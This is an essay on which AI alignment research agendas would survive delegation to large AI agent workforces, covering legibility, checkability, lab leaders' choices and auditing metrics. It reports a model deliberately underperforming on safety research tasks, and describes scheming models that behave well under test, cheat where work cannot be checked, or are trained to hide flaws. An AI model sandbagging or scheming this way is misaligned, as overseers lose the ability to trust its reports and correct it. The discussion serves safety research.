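# Which alignment research agendas would survive handoff to an AI research workforce

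## What it means to hand alignment research to AI agents

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend, even after the systems become more capable than the people supervising them. Until recently, people did nearly all of this research, but AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, now do a growing share. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes delegating more and more of AI development to its own models. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says one reason for building an automated AI researcher is that it could also work on alignment and safety.

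Suppose a company can run ten thousand copies of a model that is about as good at research as one of its senior scientists. Together the copies form an AI research workforce, made up of agents that propose ideas, run experiments, prove results and write them up. The company could assign all of them to making its chatbot lie less often, half to studying the model's internals, or fifty to developing a mathematical theory of agency. Telling them to "solve alignment" would not be enough. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that the phrase is too abstract to tell an agent what people want, and that people who have not thought hard beforehand about how to judge a plan may be unable to tell a good one from a bad one. So someone has to choose what the agents work on, and some lines of research will get thousands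 of agents while others get none.

### Agendas and theories of change

A research agenda is a line of research with its own problem, its own methods and its own account of how success would make AI safer. That account is the agenda's theory of change, the chain of steps by which the research is supposed to reduce the risk from AI. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalog of the field, has a short theory of change for most of its entries. One entry concerns extracting what a model knows but does not say. Written out in full, its chain runs roughly like this:

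1. A capable model represents facts that it does not state, for example that its developers are testing it.
2. Those facts leave a trace in the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes.
3. Researchers build a tool that translates the trace into plain statements, and try it on questions where they already know the answer.
4. The tool stays accurate on questions where they do not know the answer, and on models that are trying to deceive them.
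5. Developers run the tool on new models and catch deception that the outputs alone would hide.
6. They fix the model, or hold it back.

If any step fails, the whole process fails, and some steps are much easier to test than others. Step 3 can be tested with an ordinary experiment. Step 4 is hard to test almost by definition, because nobody knows the correct answers, and step 6 depends on managers.

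In agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, agency and rational choice are, researchers first work out what it means for any agent to be aligned, then derive impossibility results and necessary conditions, and eventually use these to design safe systems. Nearly all of the benefit comes at the last step, and an outsider would struggle to tell after a year whether the work was on track. The agenda therefore has low legibility, which is how easily someone outside an agenda, such as a lab executive, can see what it does and whether it is working.

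Seven agendas cover most of the range from legible to illegible.

Training out known failures starts with a fault that a benchmark already measures, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researcher changes the training data or method, retrains the model and keeps the changes that raise the score, which is called hill-climbing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose, test and revise methods themselves.

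Scalable oversight is research into how weak supervisors can judge stronger systems. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Researchers hope that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. How far such techniques can go is an open question. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it hard to see how they would enable ordinary crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

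Interpretability studies what goes on inside a network. Some researchers want the full circuit diagram so they can predict what a model will do in untested situations. Others settle for simpler tools that do one job now, such as a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's activations) that flags a hidden goal.

Alignment auditing and evaluations examine how a model behaves. An evaluation scores the model on set scenarios, while an audit is a more open-ended search for bad behavior or concealed aims. Scheming, in which an AI strategically pursues a hidden objective, is hard to detect because a scheming model has a strong incentive to behave well when it suspects a test.

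One strand of theoretical safety research uses complexity theory, game theory and learning theory to try to prove that a training process would produce the specified behavior, given enough good data, training time and network capacity. Other researchers can check the proof, but it is often harder to tell whether its assumptions fit a real model.

Agent foundations includes infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning and decision under deep uncertainty developed by Vanessa Kosoy and a few collaborators. Roughly, an infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one an ordinary Bayesian uses, and plans for the worst case in the set. Arb Research estimated that the research program around it had three full-time researchers in 2025. People debating handoff often cite it as a promising agenda that labs would be unlikely to support.

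Researchers who work on values study what, and whom, an AI should be aligned to. Some want AI systems to take on the norms of good human practices and institutions instead of a separate list of goals. Others look for civic rules that people with different values could all accept. Much of this research is conceptual. Neither experiment nor proof can settle it, so people judge it mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith puts philosophy, futurism and some political debate in the same category, and thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in these areas than in the sciences.

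Most agendas mix crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks have clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree, while fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done them well. Interpretability includes both. Deciding what would count as an explanation of a network is fuzzy, but once researchers have settled that, much of the remaining work is repetitive. The Apollo post gives labeling thousands of features and searching for circuits as examples of work that a lab could then automate quickly.

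### Handing over the work and handing over the choice

In a handoff of execution, agents do the research while people choose the agenda. In a handoff of direction, agents also choose the agenda. OpenAI described an early form of execution handoff in September 2026, when it wrote that "people still set our research priorities" and decide which ideas and results to follow up.

The line between the two is less clear in practice. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes trusting AI systems not to do harm that they could do from letting them make the decisions. It counts a decision as handed off if the human who formally approves it just accepts whatever the AI recommends. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbor should study the vizier. By the same test, a lab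 has handed research direction to its agents if their recommendations are the best predictor of what it will study next year, even if humans are formally in charge.

One reader of Kokotajlo's post raised the subtler case of a president who personally makes every decision but bases them all on an AI's briefings. A research director who picks from a shortlist that agents have written and ranked is in much the same position. Another reader objected that the notion of handing off trust is slippery and doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like doing so. That seems right about trust, and it probably holds for research direction too, so a lab may give up choosing its direction without ever explicitly deciding to.

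Existing definitions of handoff vary in strictness. Carlsmith reserves "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of automated alignment research. The *Handoff* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, defines it more loosely as a group of humans granting AIs a position of trust, decision-making power, or both. On this view handoff comes in degrees. It varies with how badly the AIs could betray people, how closely people still scrutinize their decisions, how easily people could reverse the handoff, and whether one person, a company or a whole government has handed over. The entry lists things a company's AIs might take charge of, starting with prioritizing between research agendas.

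Who chooses projects and who checks results are separate questions for the fate of an agenda, and a lab can answer them differently for different fields. If agents pick every project and people carefully check every result, Carlsmith would say the lab has not handed off, because people still guard the quality of the work. By the LessWrong definition, it has handed off at least in part. If people pick every project but can no longer tell whether the results are any good, the lab has come close to handoff in Carlsmith's sense, though people still decide which agendas continue. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* allows for differences between fields, in that people might defer to AIs in some domains that are hard to check while still doing the work themselves in others.

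### The alignment MVP

The plan to automate alignment research predates the agents that now make it practical. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that the field aim for a "minimum viable product" (MVP), the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike's alignment MVP was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would work faster and try more things in parallel, even if it was no smarter than the best human experts. Because judging an idea is often easier than having one, people could pick the best of a hundred or a million proposals.

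A year later this became company policy when OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with a four-year deadline. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the plan, which was to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team no longer exists, but the idea is still around.

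Carlsmith gives the main argument for building an alignment MVP. He argues that it is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. But he sets a high bar for the MVP, which must safely perform all the cognitive tasks of alignment research, including philosophy, at or above the level of top human experts. Having an MVP need not mean handing off the research, since its safety may still depend on human supervision.

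The weak point is the premise that people can recognize a good proposal. Leike argued that if people cannot evaluate proposals even with AI help, good ideas from human researchers will get stuck too. That is a fair point, but human researchers produce few proposals and spend years defending them, whereas an AI workforce might produce thousands in a week, some tailored to whatever measure the reviewers use.

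### What agents can do at the end of 2026

Today's agents fall short of Carlsmith's bar. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

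Anthropic estimates that its model Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), a number that must depend heavily on what counts as leading. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, November 2026). Outsiders can check little of METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

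OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This suggests that the handoff of execution is well under way, but that agents have barely begun to set research direction. The evidence is weak, however, because a paragraph of advice on what to study next can matter more than a large amount of code.

Company leaders' forecasts for full automation, which Arb Research collected in 2025, range from mid-2027 to as late as 2035. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence is insufficient to forecast the path automation will take.

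### What it takes for an agenda to survive

"Survival" has no settled meaning in this field, so this report uses a working definition in which an agenda survives handoff if it passes five tests.

1. **It is chosen.** Some person or agent with the authority to assign work puts agents on it. Labs drop agendas without any help from AI, of course. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into readable features, down its list of priorities after disappointing results on practical tasks.
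2. **It gets strong models and computing power.** Ten agents running last year's model are a poor substitute for a thousand running this year's. Methods that involve training at scale also need support from company leaders at a time when every other team wants the same chips.
3. **It breaks into tasks that agents can do.** The Apollo post expects agents to take over much of the technical work on evaluations and monitoring before they are much use at threat modeling, which means working out how an AI might come to cause harm. An agenda whose next step is "find the right concept" gives a research intern little to start on.
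4. **Its results can be judged.** Otherwise good work is lost among slop, research that looks sound on a quick review and is not. Carlsmith is most confident where a number goes up or down, fairly confident about experiments and mathematics, and least confident about conceptual work.
5. **Its results are acted on.** Somebody has to change how a model is trained, tested or released because of them. An agenda can produce papers for years without making any model safer.

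The five tests affect one another. A manager who cannot judge an agenda's results has little reason to choose it, and an agenda that nobody chooses never gets the computing power that might have produced results worth judging. An agenda also doesn't have to pass all five tests within one organization. A mathematician outside the labs can start working on infra-Bayesianism without anyone's permission, but she is limited to the models the labs have released and the computing power she can pay for. If she proves something useful, she will still have to persuade a lab to use it.

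## Who directs the agents: lab leaders or anyone with access

Much of the disagreement over who will choose the agents' work had already appeared in one comment thread from April 2025. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) had suggested that people keep developing even hopelessly unfinished agendas, because future AI researchers could take them up. Commenters argued about whether any would. Nikola Jurkovic thought this depended on the leaders of AI companies. John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory outside the labs, thought lab leaders would hardly matter, since anyone can pay to use a strong model.

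### The case for persuading lab leaders

Jurkovic's argument runs as follows:

1. Agents in a lab work on what its leaders choose, or on what AIs choose if the leaders defer to them.
2. The lab's agents are therefore unlikely to pursue an agenda that its leaders do not respect.
3. Whatever people do now to develop such an agenda will probably have been for nothing.
4. So researchers should put much of their effort into credibility, and into a theory of change that many people accept.

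The third step also depends on the premise that only the agents inside labs will count. Jurkovic's comment assumes this without defending it. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), a longer post Jurkovic wrote a few months earlier, does defend it. In the post's scenario, from 2027 the leaders of an AI company mainly decide how to divide millions of agents among safety, AI development, military applications and other uses. Outside researchers matter before then, though labs implement only a small part of their work. After that, outside researchers probably become irrelevant because national security secrecy widens the gap between what the public and the labs know.

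The post's rule for researchers outside the labs is to multiply the importance of a research direction by the probability that a lab will use it. If one agenda is ten times as important as another but has a 2 percent chance of use, compared with 50 percent for the other, the rule favors the less important agenda by 0.5 to 0.2. Jurkovic suggests asking whether people at a lab would share a piece of research on their Slack, as a rough test of whether the lab would use it.

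Jurkovic allowed for exceptions. Agents might see the value of an unpopular agenda themselves and persuade lab leaders to spend computing power on it, or they might have enough freedom to work on it without asking.

The comment also advised researchers to prepare for jobs supervising large numbers of agents. For a while, agents may be very good at carrying out research but still poor at managing it, and labs will then want human experts to manage them. Those jobs will be harder to get without recognizable credentials or good relations with a lab. The comment's other advice was to put off projects that need a lot of engineering until agents make engineering cheap.

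Jurkovic noticed that some of this advice conflicts, because engineering-heavy results may be the easiest for outsiders to appreciate. A theorist who wants a lab's attention could spend six months building a working demonstration, or wait a year or two and have agents build it in an afternoon. By then, though, the lab may have assigned its agents to other work. Waiting is probably sensible if lab leaders already respect the agenda, but researchers with an obscure agenda may have to build the demonstration themselves now.

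The 2024 story also had the US government locking down the AI companies in late 2026, which seems to be behind schedule. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) treats federal action as something to lobby for if an incident occurs roughly ten times as severe as any so far. The emphasis on people with power inside labs remains, but the main request has changed. Jurkovic now ranks persuading labs to slow down or pause among the most promising things to do. For those still working on alignment and control, Jurkovic wants labs to give safety more computing power.

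### Infra-Bayesianism and its more legible neighbors

Suppose infra-Bayesianism is the best route to alignment, but the evidence for this makes sense only to safety researchers, not to other machine-learning researchers or executives. Labs would still be very unlikely to devote their whole automated alignment research budget to it. Some people conclude that it would be better to look for similar agendas that keep much of its promise and that labs could understand.

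It would probably be easier to persuade lab leaders to assign agents to the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Its prospects may even have improved, since its head, Paul Christiano, recently joined OpenAI's board, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Board members don't assign agents to projects, but Christiano used to lead alignment at OpenAI, and few theorists can get a lab's leaders to listen so easily.

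The example sets the bar too high, however, because an agenda can survive on much less than the whole budget. If a lab with ten thousand agents gave fifty of them to infra-Bayesianism, that would be half a percent of its workforce and about seventeen times the three full-time researchers the program had in 2025. A lab might do this as a small gamble, even if its leaders weren't convinced by the agenda. But it would have to know the agenda existed, and obscure work is easy to miss. Arb Research tried to include early and illegible work in its review of the field, but admits that it mostly failed and captured work that people could already write papers about.

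A neighboring agenda may be easy to explain to an executive but leave out what made the original useful for alignment. This could happen with a version of infra-Bayesianism that drops worst-case planning, if worst-case planning turns out to be essential.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai raises the more basic worry that solving the safety problems leaders already understand leaves less time for the ones they don't. Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to release a model while they can see an unsolved safety problem, so solving the problems they can see brings the release forward. A researcher who switches from an obscure problem to one leaders understand may therefore do little good, or even some harm. Dai thinks that making an obscure problem clear to leaders is almost as good as solving it. This fits Jurkovic's advice to win leaders over, but it counts against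 switching problems to do so.

One commenter on Dai's post doubted that leaders ever delay releases over visible problems, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler." If they don't, solving those problems doesn't speed up releases, and most of Dai's case against legible work fails.

### The case for working outside the labs

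Wentworth agreed with Jurkovic that researchers should ask whether AI researchers will pursue their direction, but thought Jurkovic had "entirely the wrong picture" of who decides. No lab has a large, lasting lead, and the best models do not stay private for long. As long as even one leading lab keeps selling access roughly as labs did in 2025, the public will have models close to the best. Outside researchers can then use those models for their own agendas without any executive's approval, as some were already doing. Wentworth therefore advised building the skills needed to get good work out of AI researchers.

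Wentworth disputes the premise that only the labs' own agents count. If he is right, the probability in Jurkovic's rule should be the chance that anyone's agents pursue the agenda. For infra-Bayesianism, that chance is far higher than the chance that a lab's agents do.

Outsiders would still need to persuade a lab to use their results, so Jurkovic's Slack test applies again. A finished theorem with a working example may be much more persuasive than a promising research program. If so, following Wentworth's advice is a decent way to gain the credibility Jurkovic wants researchers to have. Their advice also overlaps on what to practice, since someone who has spent a year managing agents on a private project has learned much of what a lab would want in a supervisor.

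### Whether outsiders could keep up

Lucas Teixeira replied that labs do have a lasting advantage in computing power. He argued that once AI can automate research, labs will shift much of that power to their own projects, and automated research elsewhere will no longer be competitive. Wentworth answered that the labs are separate actors. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Facebook all have plenty of computing power, and outsiders need only one of them to sell access to its models.

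Teixeira thought this missed the point, which is how fast alignment research moves compared with the research that makes AI more powerful. Suppose that, without AI help, an agenda pursued outside the labs would take eight years and dangerous AI would take ten, so the agenda would finish first. If public models made the outside researchers four times as fast, but the labs' own models and chips made the labs ten times as fast, the agenda would take two years and dangerous AI only one, so the agenda would finish too late. Teixeira concluded that anyone who wants to speed up long-term research still has to convince lab leaders that it is worth pursuing.

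Wentworth found this hard to follow and responded to several possible readings of it. Wentworth argued that developing models and using them take different skills, so it makes economic sense for some companies to develop models and sell them to others, and that more capable AI does not change this. Some labs might keep their models to themselves, but Wentworth doubted that all of them would. Wentworth also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold alignment research back at all, and called it "completely silly" to picture alignment and capabilities as two curves that each rise with the computing power used for them.

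Wentworth has a point about the two curves, since ten times the chips will not produce ten times as many good definitions of agency. But the race in the example requires only a deadline that the labs can bring forward faster than outsiders can work, and computing power is just one way for that to happen. The doubt about computing power is also more convincing for human theorists, who need little beyond time and a whiteboard, than for agents, which use chips for every hour of thinking. Wentworth acknowledged that one could argue along these lines.

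Thane Ruthenis challenged the assumption that somebody will always sell access to AI models, arguing that the same pressures might push most labs to stop at about the same level of capability. Models might become so useful for cyberattacks that serving them brings lawsuits and political trouble, or so good at running businesses that a lab earns more by hiring bright people and setting up wholly owned start-ups in-house. In a milder version, labs sell only to large, wealthy customers whose identity they have checked. Chinese and open-source developers might continue to release models, but Ruthenis expected them to be fewer and further behind.

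Convergence matters because Wentworth's argument relies on there being several labs. If each of five labs has an 80 percent chance of withdrawing its best models, and they decide independently, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one keeps selling. If all five respond to the same pressure in the same way, that chance falls to 20 percent.

Ruthenis also pointed out that a model only slightly behind in time can be far behind in ability. When progress is slow, a public model 90 days behind the best is nearly as good, but when progress is very fast, 90 days could be the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Ruthenis therefore wanted a company friendly to safety research to arrange early access to the strongest models, perhaps from Anthropic, and share it with a range of trusted alignment researchers. An agenda would then need only one sympathetic supplier, rather than the respect of lab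 leaders in general.

Wentworth did not answer Ruthenis in the thread. Another commenter objected to the start-up scenario, arguing that AI executives have no idea why other industries move slowly and would run such companies badly.

### What the facts could settle

Some of the factual premises in this dispute have since been partly tested. Jurkovic's first premise, that lab leaders decide what the agents do, matches OpenAI's account of its own research in September 2026, in which people still set the priorities. It is less clear how many agents leaders will assign to alignment. Arb Research estimated that in 2025 safety teams made up less than 5 percent of human staff at the lab with the largest share and less than 1 percent at the lab with the smallest. If leaders divide their agents in similar proportions, alignment agendas will be competing for a small share of them, regardless of which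 agendas are legible.

Wentworth's prediction that labs would keep selling access to their models has held up fairly well. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, it was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. Ruthenis thought dangerous cyber ability was one of the things that might end public access, but in this case it didn't. The business reasons for keeping models in-house are still largely untested, and a public release doesn't show how much better the unreleased models are.

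At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a 90-day lag is equivalent to about 180 days at the old pace, which is a real but modest handicap. GPT-4 came out about four years after GPT-2, so the field would have to move roughly sixteen times as fast as it did then to make that much progress in 90 days. Ruthenis is worried about a period that had not arrived by late 2026, but if progress keeps accelerating, Wentworth's advice could go from right to wrong within a year.

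Researchers could also test whether computing power limits alignment research, and the answer probably differs between agendas. They could give the same open problem to agents with a budget of $1,000 and to agents with $100,000, then have experts compare the results without knowing which budget produced them. An agenda on which the extra money made little difference would be a good one to pursue from outside a lab. Nobody in the thread offered evidence of this kind.

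## The view that checkable work will be pursued first

Jurkovic and Wentworth both assume that someone's choices will matter, but they disagree about whose. Another view is that agents will mostly do work that people can check, no matter who runs the agents. On this view, an executive who admired agent foundations and a mathematician paying for her own agents would face the same problem, because neither could easily tell whether the agents were making progress.

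On this view, agents improve fastest at tasks with a reliable test, because developers train them by rewarding success and need some way to recognize it. The same test lets an agent try hundreds of variations overnight without waiting for a person to read each one. A manager who sees the score rise then has a reason to assign more agents to the task.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) adds that running alignment experiments takes much the same abilities as research that makes AI more powerful. Labs are building those abilities anyway, so agents will probably become good at empirical alignment research without any special effort.

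Recent tests suggest that agents' abilities are uneven in the way this view predicts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving at tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

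Researchers already choose work for agents based on how easily the results can be checked. Anthropic chose well-understood failures for its automated alignment researchers because success is much harder to measure in scalable oversight or in getting a model to reveal what it knows. The LessWrong user frmsaul (2026) reports in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that labs are building or buying safety research tasks with numerical scores, and that at least two small data companies specialize in them.

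### Carlsmith's three classes

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge "number-go-up" research mainly by whether a precise metric improved. The standard example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Some alignment research is also of this kind, such as work to reduce how often a model flatters users or cheats on its tasks.

People judge work in "normal science" by asking whether an experiment was well run, whether the interpretation fits the other data and what it predicts, rather than by a single score. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this category, and credits the good record of these fields to repeated contact with experiment and to formal methods such as proof. Fields with less of either tend to struggle, such as economics, where controlled experiments are often impossible. Much alignment research is normal science, including the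 finding that a model trained to write insecure code can become misaligned in unrelated ways.

Carlsmith classifies work as "conceptual research" by how people have to judge it, not by how much thought went into it. He would exclude Einstein's relativity, though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. He includes attempts to formalize agency, accounts of how AI might come to cause harm, and overall safety strategies.

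Research that is hard to check can become easier to check. Deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, was once a topic for theorists, but researchers can now run experiments on parts of it. An agenda that AI agents neglect this year could therefore become attractive once models are capable enough to test its ideas on.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about agendas whose results researchers can check by experiment or formal proof. Alignment researchers can experiment unusually easily because they can inspect and alter a model's internals and run tests at computer speed, often with less computing power than capabilities research needs. Scheming that arises in pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, would be an exception, because researchers might have to repeat that stage many times to study it. Carlsmith is less sure that conceptual research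 will be hard to automate. He found models decent at philosophy in 2025, and an agent doing philosophy doesn't have to wait for laboratory results.

Empirical research is somewhat harder to hand over than Carlsmith's classes make it look, because somebody still has to decide what to measure. Cotton-Barratt thinks designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and groups it with conceptual work when considering automation. If that is right, agents could take over nearly all the experiments on honesty while people were still arguing about what it means for a model to be honest.

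frmsaul agrees that people must still choose the metrics, but thinks that even AIs nobody trusts could do number-go-up tasks, since anyone can measure the result. That holds for the result, but a score doesn't reveal how well the agent could have done. By frmsaul's account, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks.

### Using experiments to automate the rest

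Carlsmith still wants labs to do conceptual research, and he expects safe superintelligence to require more of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major untestable conceptual advances. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which doesn't necessarily take much physics. He proposes automating empirical research first, then using that automated research to develop better ways of judging other research.

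Many of the experiments he proposes use questions to which somebody already knows the answer:

- Two AIs debate the question, and researchers see whether the true answer wins over a judge who starts out ignorant.
- Developers leave recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialties then try to reproduce the results with the model's help.
- Researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether some form of AI assistance helps those people catch them.
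- A model trained only on data up to a certain date forecasts events that have since happened.

Agents could run huge numbers of such experiments and keep the methods that work best. But the planted mistakes are a limited test, because somebody understood each one well enough to write it, and mistakes that nobody has thought of may be harder to catch.

People can also judge the AI researcher instead of its research. Suppose they can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3. They could train a model on level 1, test whether it does equally good work at level 2, and treat success as evidence that it would do so at level 3. A scheming model could pass this test by working honestly at level 2 and then cheat at level 3, so Carlsmith gives special weight to research on detecting and preventing scheming.

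Commercial demand may help. Companies also want AI to design products and plan business strategies, where success is hard to measure, so they will pay for better methods of judging such work. Carlsmith warns that those methods could arrive too late, after labs have used agents to build much more powerful systems. Even if they arrive in time, a lab would still have to choose to assign agents to conceptual agendas.

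### Four ways in which agendas differ

How much an agenda gains from thousands of agents depends on more than Carlsmith's classes. Besides legibility to labs, four things matter.

Apparent progress can mislead. A few years ago, interpretability researchers could produce striking results by explaining perhaps 40 to 60 percent of some model behavior, but the part that matters for safety may only appear once 99 percent or more is explained. AI agents could produce many more such results without anyone getting better at telling which ones matter. AI control, which tries to stop a model from doing harm even if it is scheming, has less of this problem because researchers can have a model attempt sabotage in a test environment and count how often it succeeds.

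Agendas also differ in how much of their work can happen in parallel. If a control team has a thousand separate experiments that take a day each, a thousand agents can finish them in a day. Agent foundations has central problems that researchers must make progress on before they can do much else, such as how to find the concepts an AI uses and match them to human ones. If a theory needs a hundred steps that each take a day and build on the one before, it takes a hundred days even with a thousand agents. The extra agents can try different approaches to the same step, but that helps much less.

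Work that can be done in parallel may still consist of long tasks. Different teams can build test models for alignment audits at the same time, but each model may take months. Training out a known failure such as sycophancy splits into much shorter tasks, each a round of hill-climbing on a small model. Agents can take over tasks of a few hours well before they can manage ones that take months, so work on training out known failures would speed up sooner.

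Some agendas are more directly relevant than others to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Suppose one team tries to prevent scheming by making a model behave well under every attack anyone can devise. Another team uses interpretability to find the parts of the model that represent its objectives, and makes only those parts robust. If AI agents sped up both teams equally, the interpretability team would probably finish first because its problem is smaller.

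An agenda's directness matters for whether agents should work on it, but has little effect on whether they will. An agenda could have reliable feedback, short tasks and plenty of parallel work, yet contribute almost nothing to aligning superintelligence.

### A ranking of ten fields

In May 2026, a newcomer to technical AI safety ranked ten fields by how likely agents were to take over the whole research process. The newcomer scored each field from 1 to 5 on how easily people can verify its results and on how much incentive labs have to automate it. The last column below, which is not in the original ranking, multiplies the two scores as a check.

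| Field, in the author's order | Feedback quality | Economic incentive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| AI control | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Model organisms (models given a flaw on purpose, for study) | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after narrow training) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Evaluations | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Technical governance | 3 | 2 | 6 |
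| Field building | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Theoretical work on values | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the scores reverses the order of the author's top two fields. The author put scalable oversight first because automating the other fields depends on it, and the scores don't account for that dependence. The author also conceded that this may be circular, since agents might need good oversight before they could be trusted to do research on it.

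These are one newcomer's rough estimates, and the 5 for interpretability feedback is especially doubtful. That score is reasonable for steering, where a researcher alters a model's activations and observes the output, but much less so for explaining a whole network, where partial explanations have misled people before. The incentive scores also reintroduce the labs' preferences, which the argument from checkability was supposed to make less important. Model organisms would rank second on feedback alone.

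### The case for an agreed metric

If most of the agents work on checkable problems, researchers could try to make more of their work checkable. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes this for alignment auditing. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, points out that alignment researchers often can't say exactly what they are trying to improve, unlike people who design network architectures or training algorithms.

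He thinks this causes several problems. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and nobody can tell whether debate or interpretability deserves more investment. The field defers to a few prominent people who disagree with one another. A researcher may learn whether a project went well only from how others receive the finished paper.

Marks's alternative relies on auditing games. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, then have an AI agent investigate the model many times, with and without a particular tool. If the agent finds the flaw more often with the tool, the tool helps. An auditing researcher's job would then be to build tools that raise the agent's success rate on a standard set of test models.

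One example is model diffing, which looks for differences between two models, such as the same model before and after further training. Marks writes that a researcher might currently try a new technique on some models and see whether the results look right. Under his proposal, the researcher would measure whether the technique helps an agent discover, for example, that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned. This task would also be easy to assign to a thousand agents.

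Marks claimed only that the proposed metric had the right general form, because the field then had just one high-quality test model for open-ended audits. He also worried, in an appendix to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, that researchers could develop tools that find implanted flaws but miss natural ones.

### Ngo's objection and Marks's answer

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms, because great science produces new concepts that people can't score on the same scale as the old ones. Ngo argued that it would have been about as hard to predict which open problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve as to come up with the theory. Ngo also thinks that alignment is a serious problem largely because machine learning researchers have pursued better numbers instead of explaining how artificial minds work, and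 that making alignment research more like the rest of the field would therefore be a step backward.

Ngo mainly argues that a bad metric is worse than none because it leads people astray. Judging the quality of research is the core skill of a scientist, and junior researchers who optimize someone else's metric don't learn it. Ngo would rather they disagreed with one another and pursued their own bets. Ngo thinks the things Marks lists as costs are mostly to be expected in a young, confusing field that is making progress.

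Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said he was proposing one specific metric, after long thought and technical work on auditing, rather than asking people to invent metrics in general. He wanted to hear what was wrong with that one. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as physicists did in 1945 with the atomic bomb. In his view, Ngo's argument counts against naming any concrete problem in advance, with or without a metric.

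Marks has the stronger argument about auditing itself, because Ngo never explains why success in auditing games would be a misleading measure. But Ngo's general warning becomes more serious after a handoff. A graduate student might come to doubt a bad metric after a year of work and change course, but there could be ten thousand agents trained to raise that metric, and they may have no such doubts.

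### What the facts could settle

Whether junior researchers should follow a shared metric or their own judgment depends partly on what one wants from a science. It also depends on disputed factual questions, such as whether a tool that does well on some test models also does well on others.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), including Marks, carried out much of Marks's proposal in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An investigating agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. With the best tool, in which a second model writes varied passages for the tested model to continue, this rose to 58 percent.

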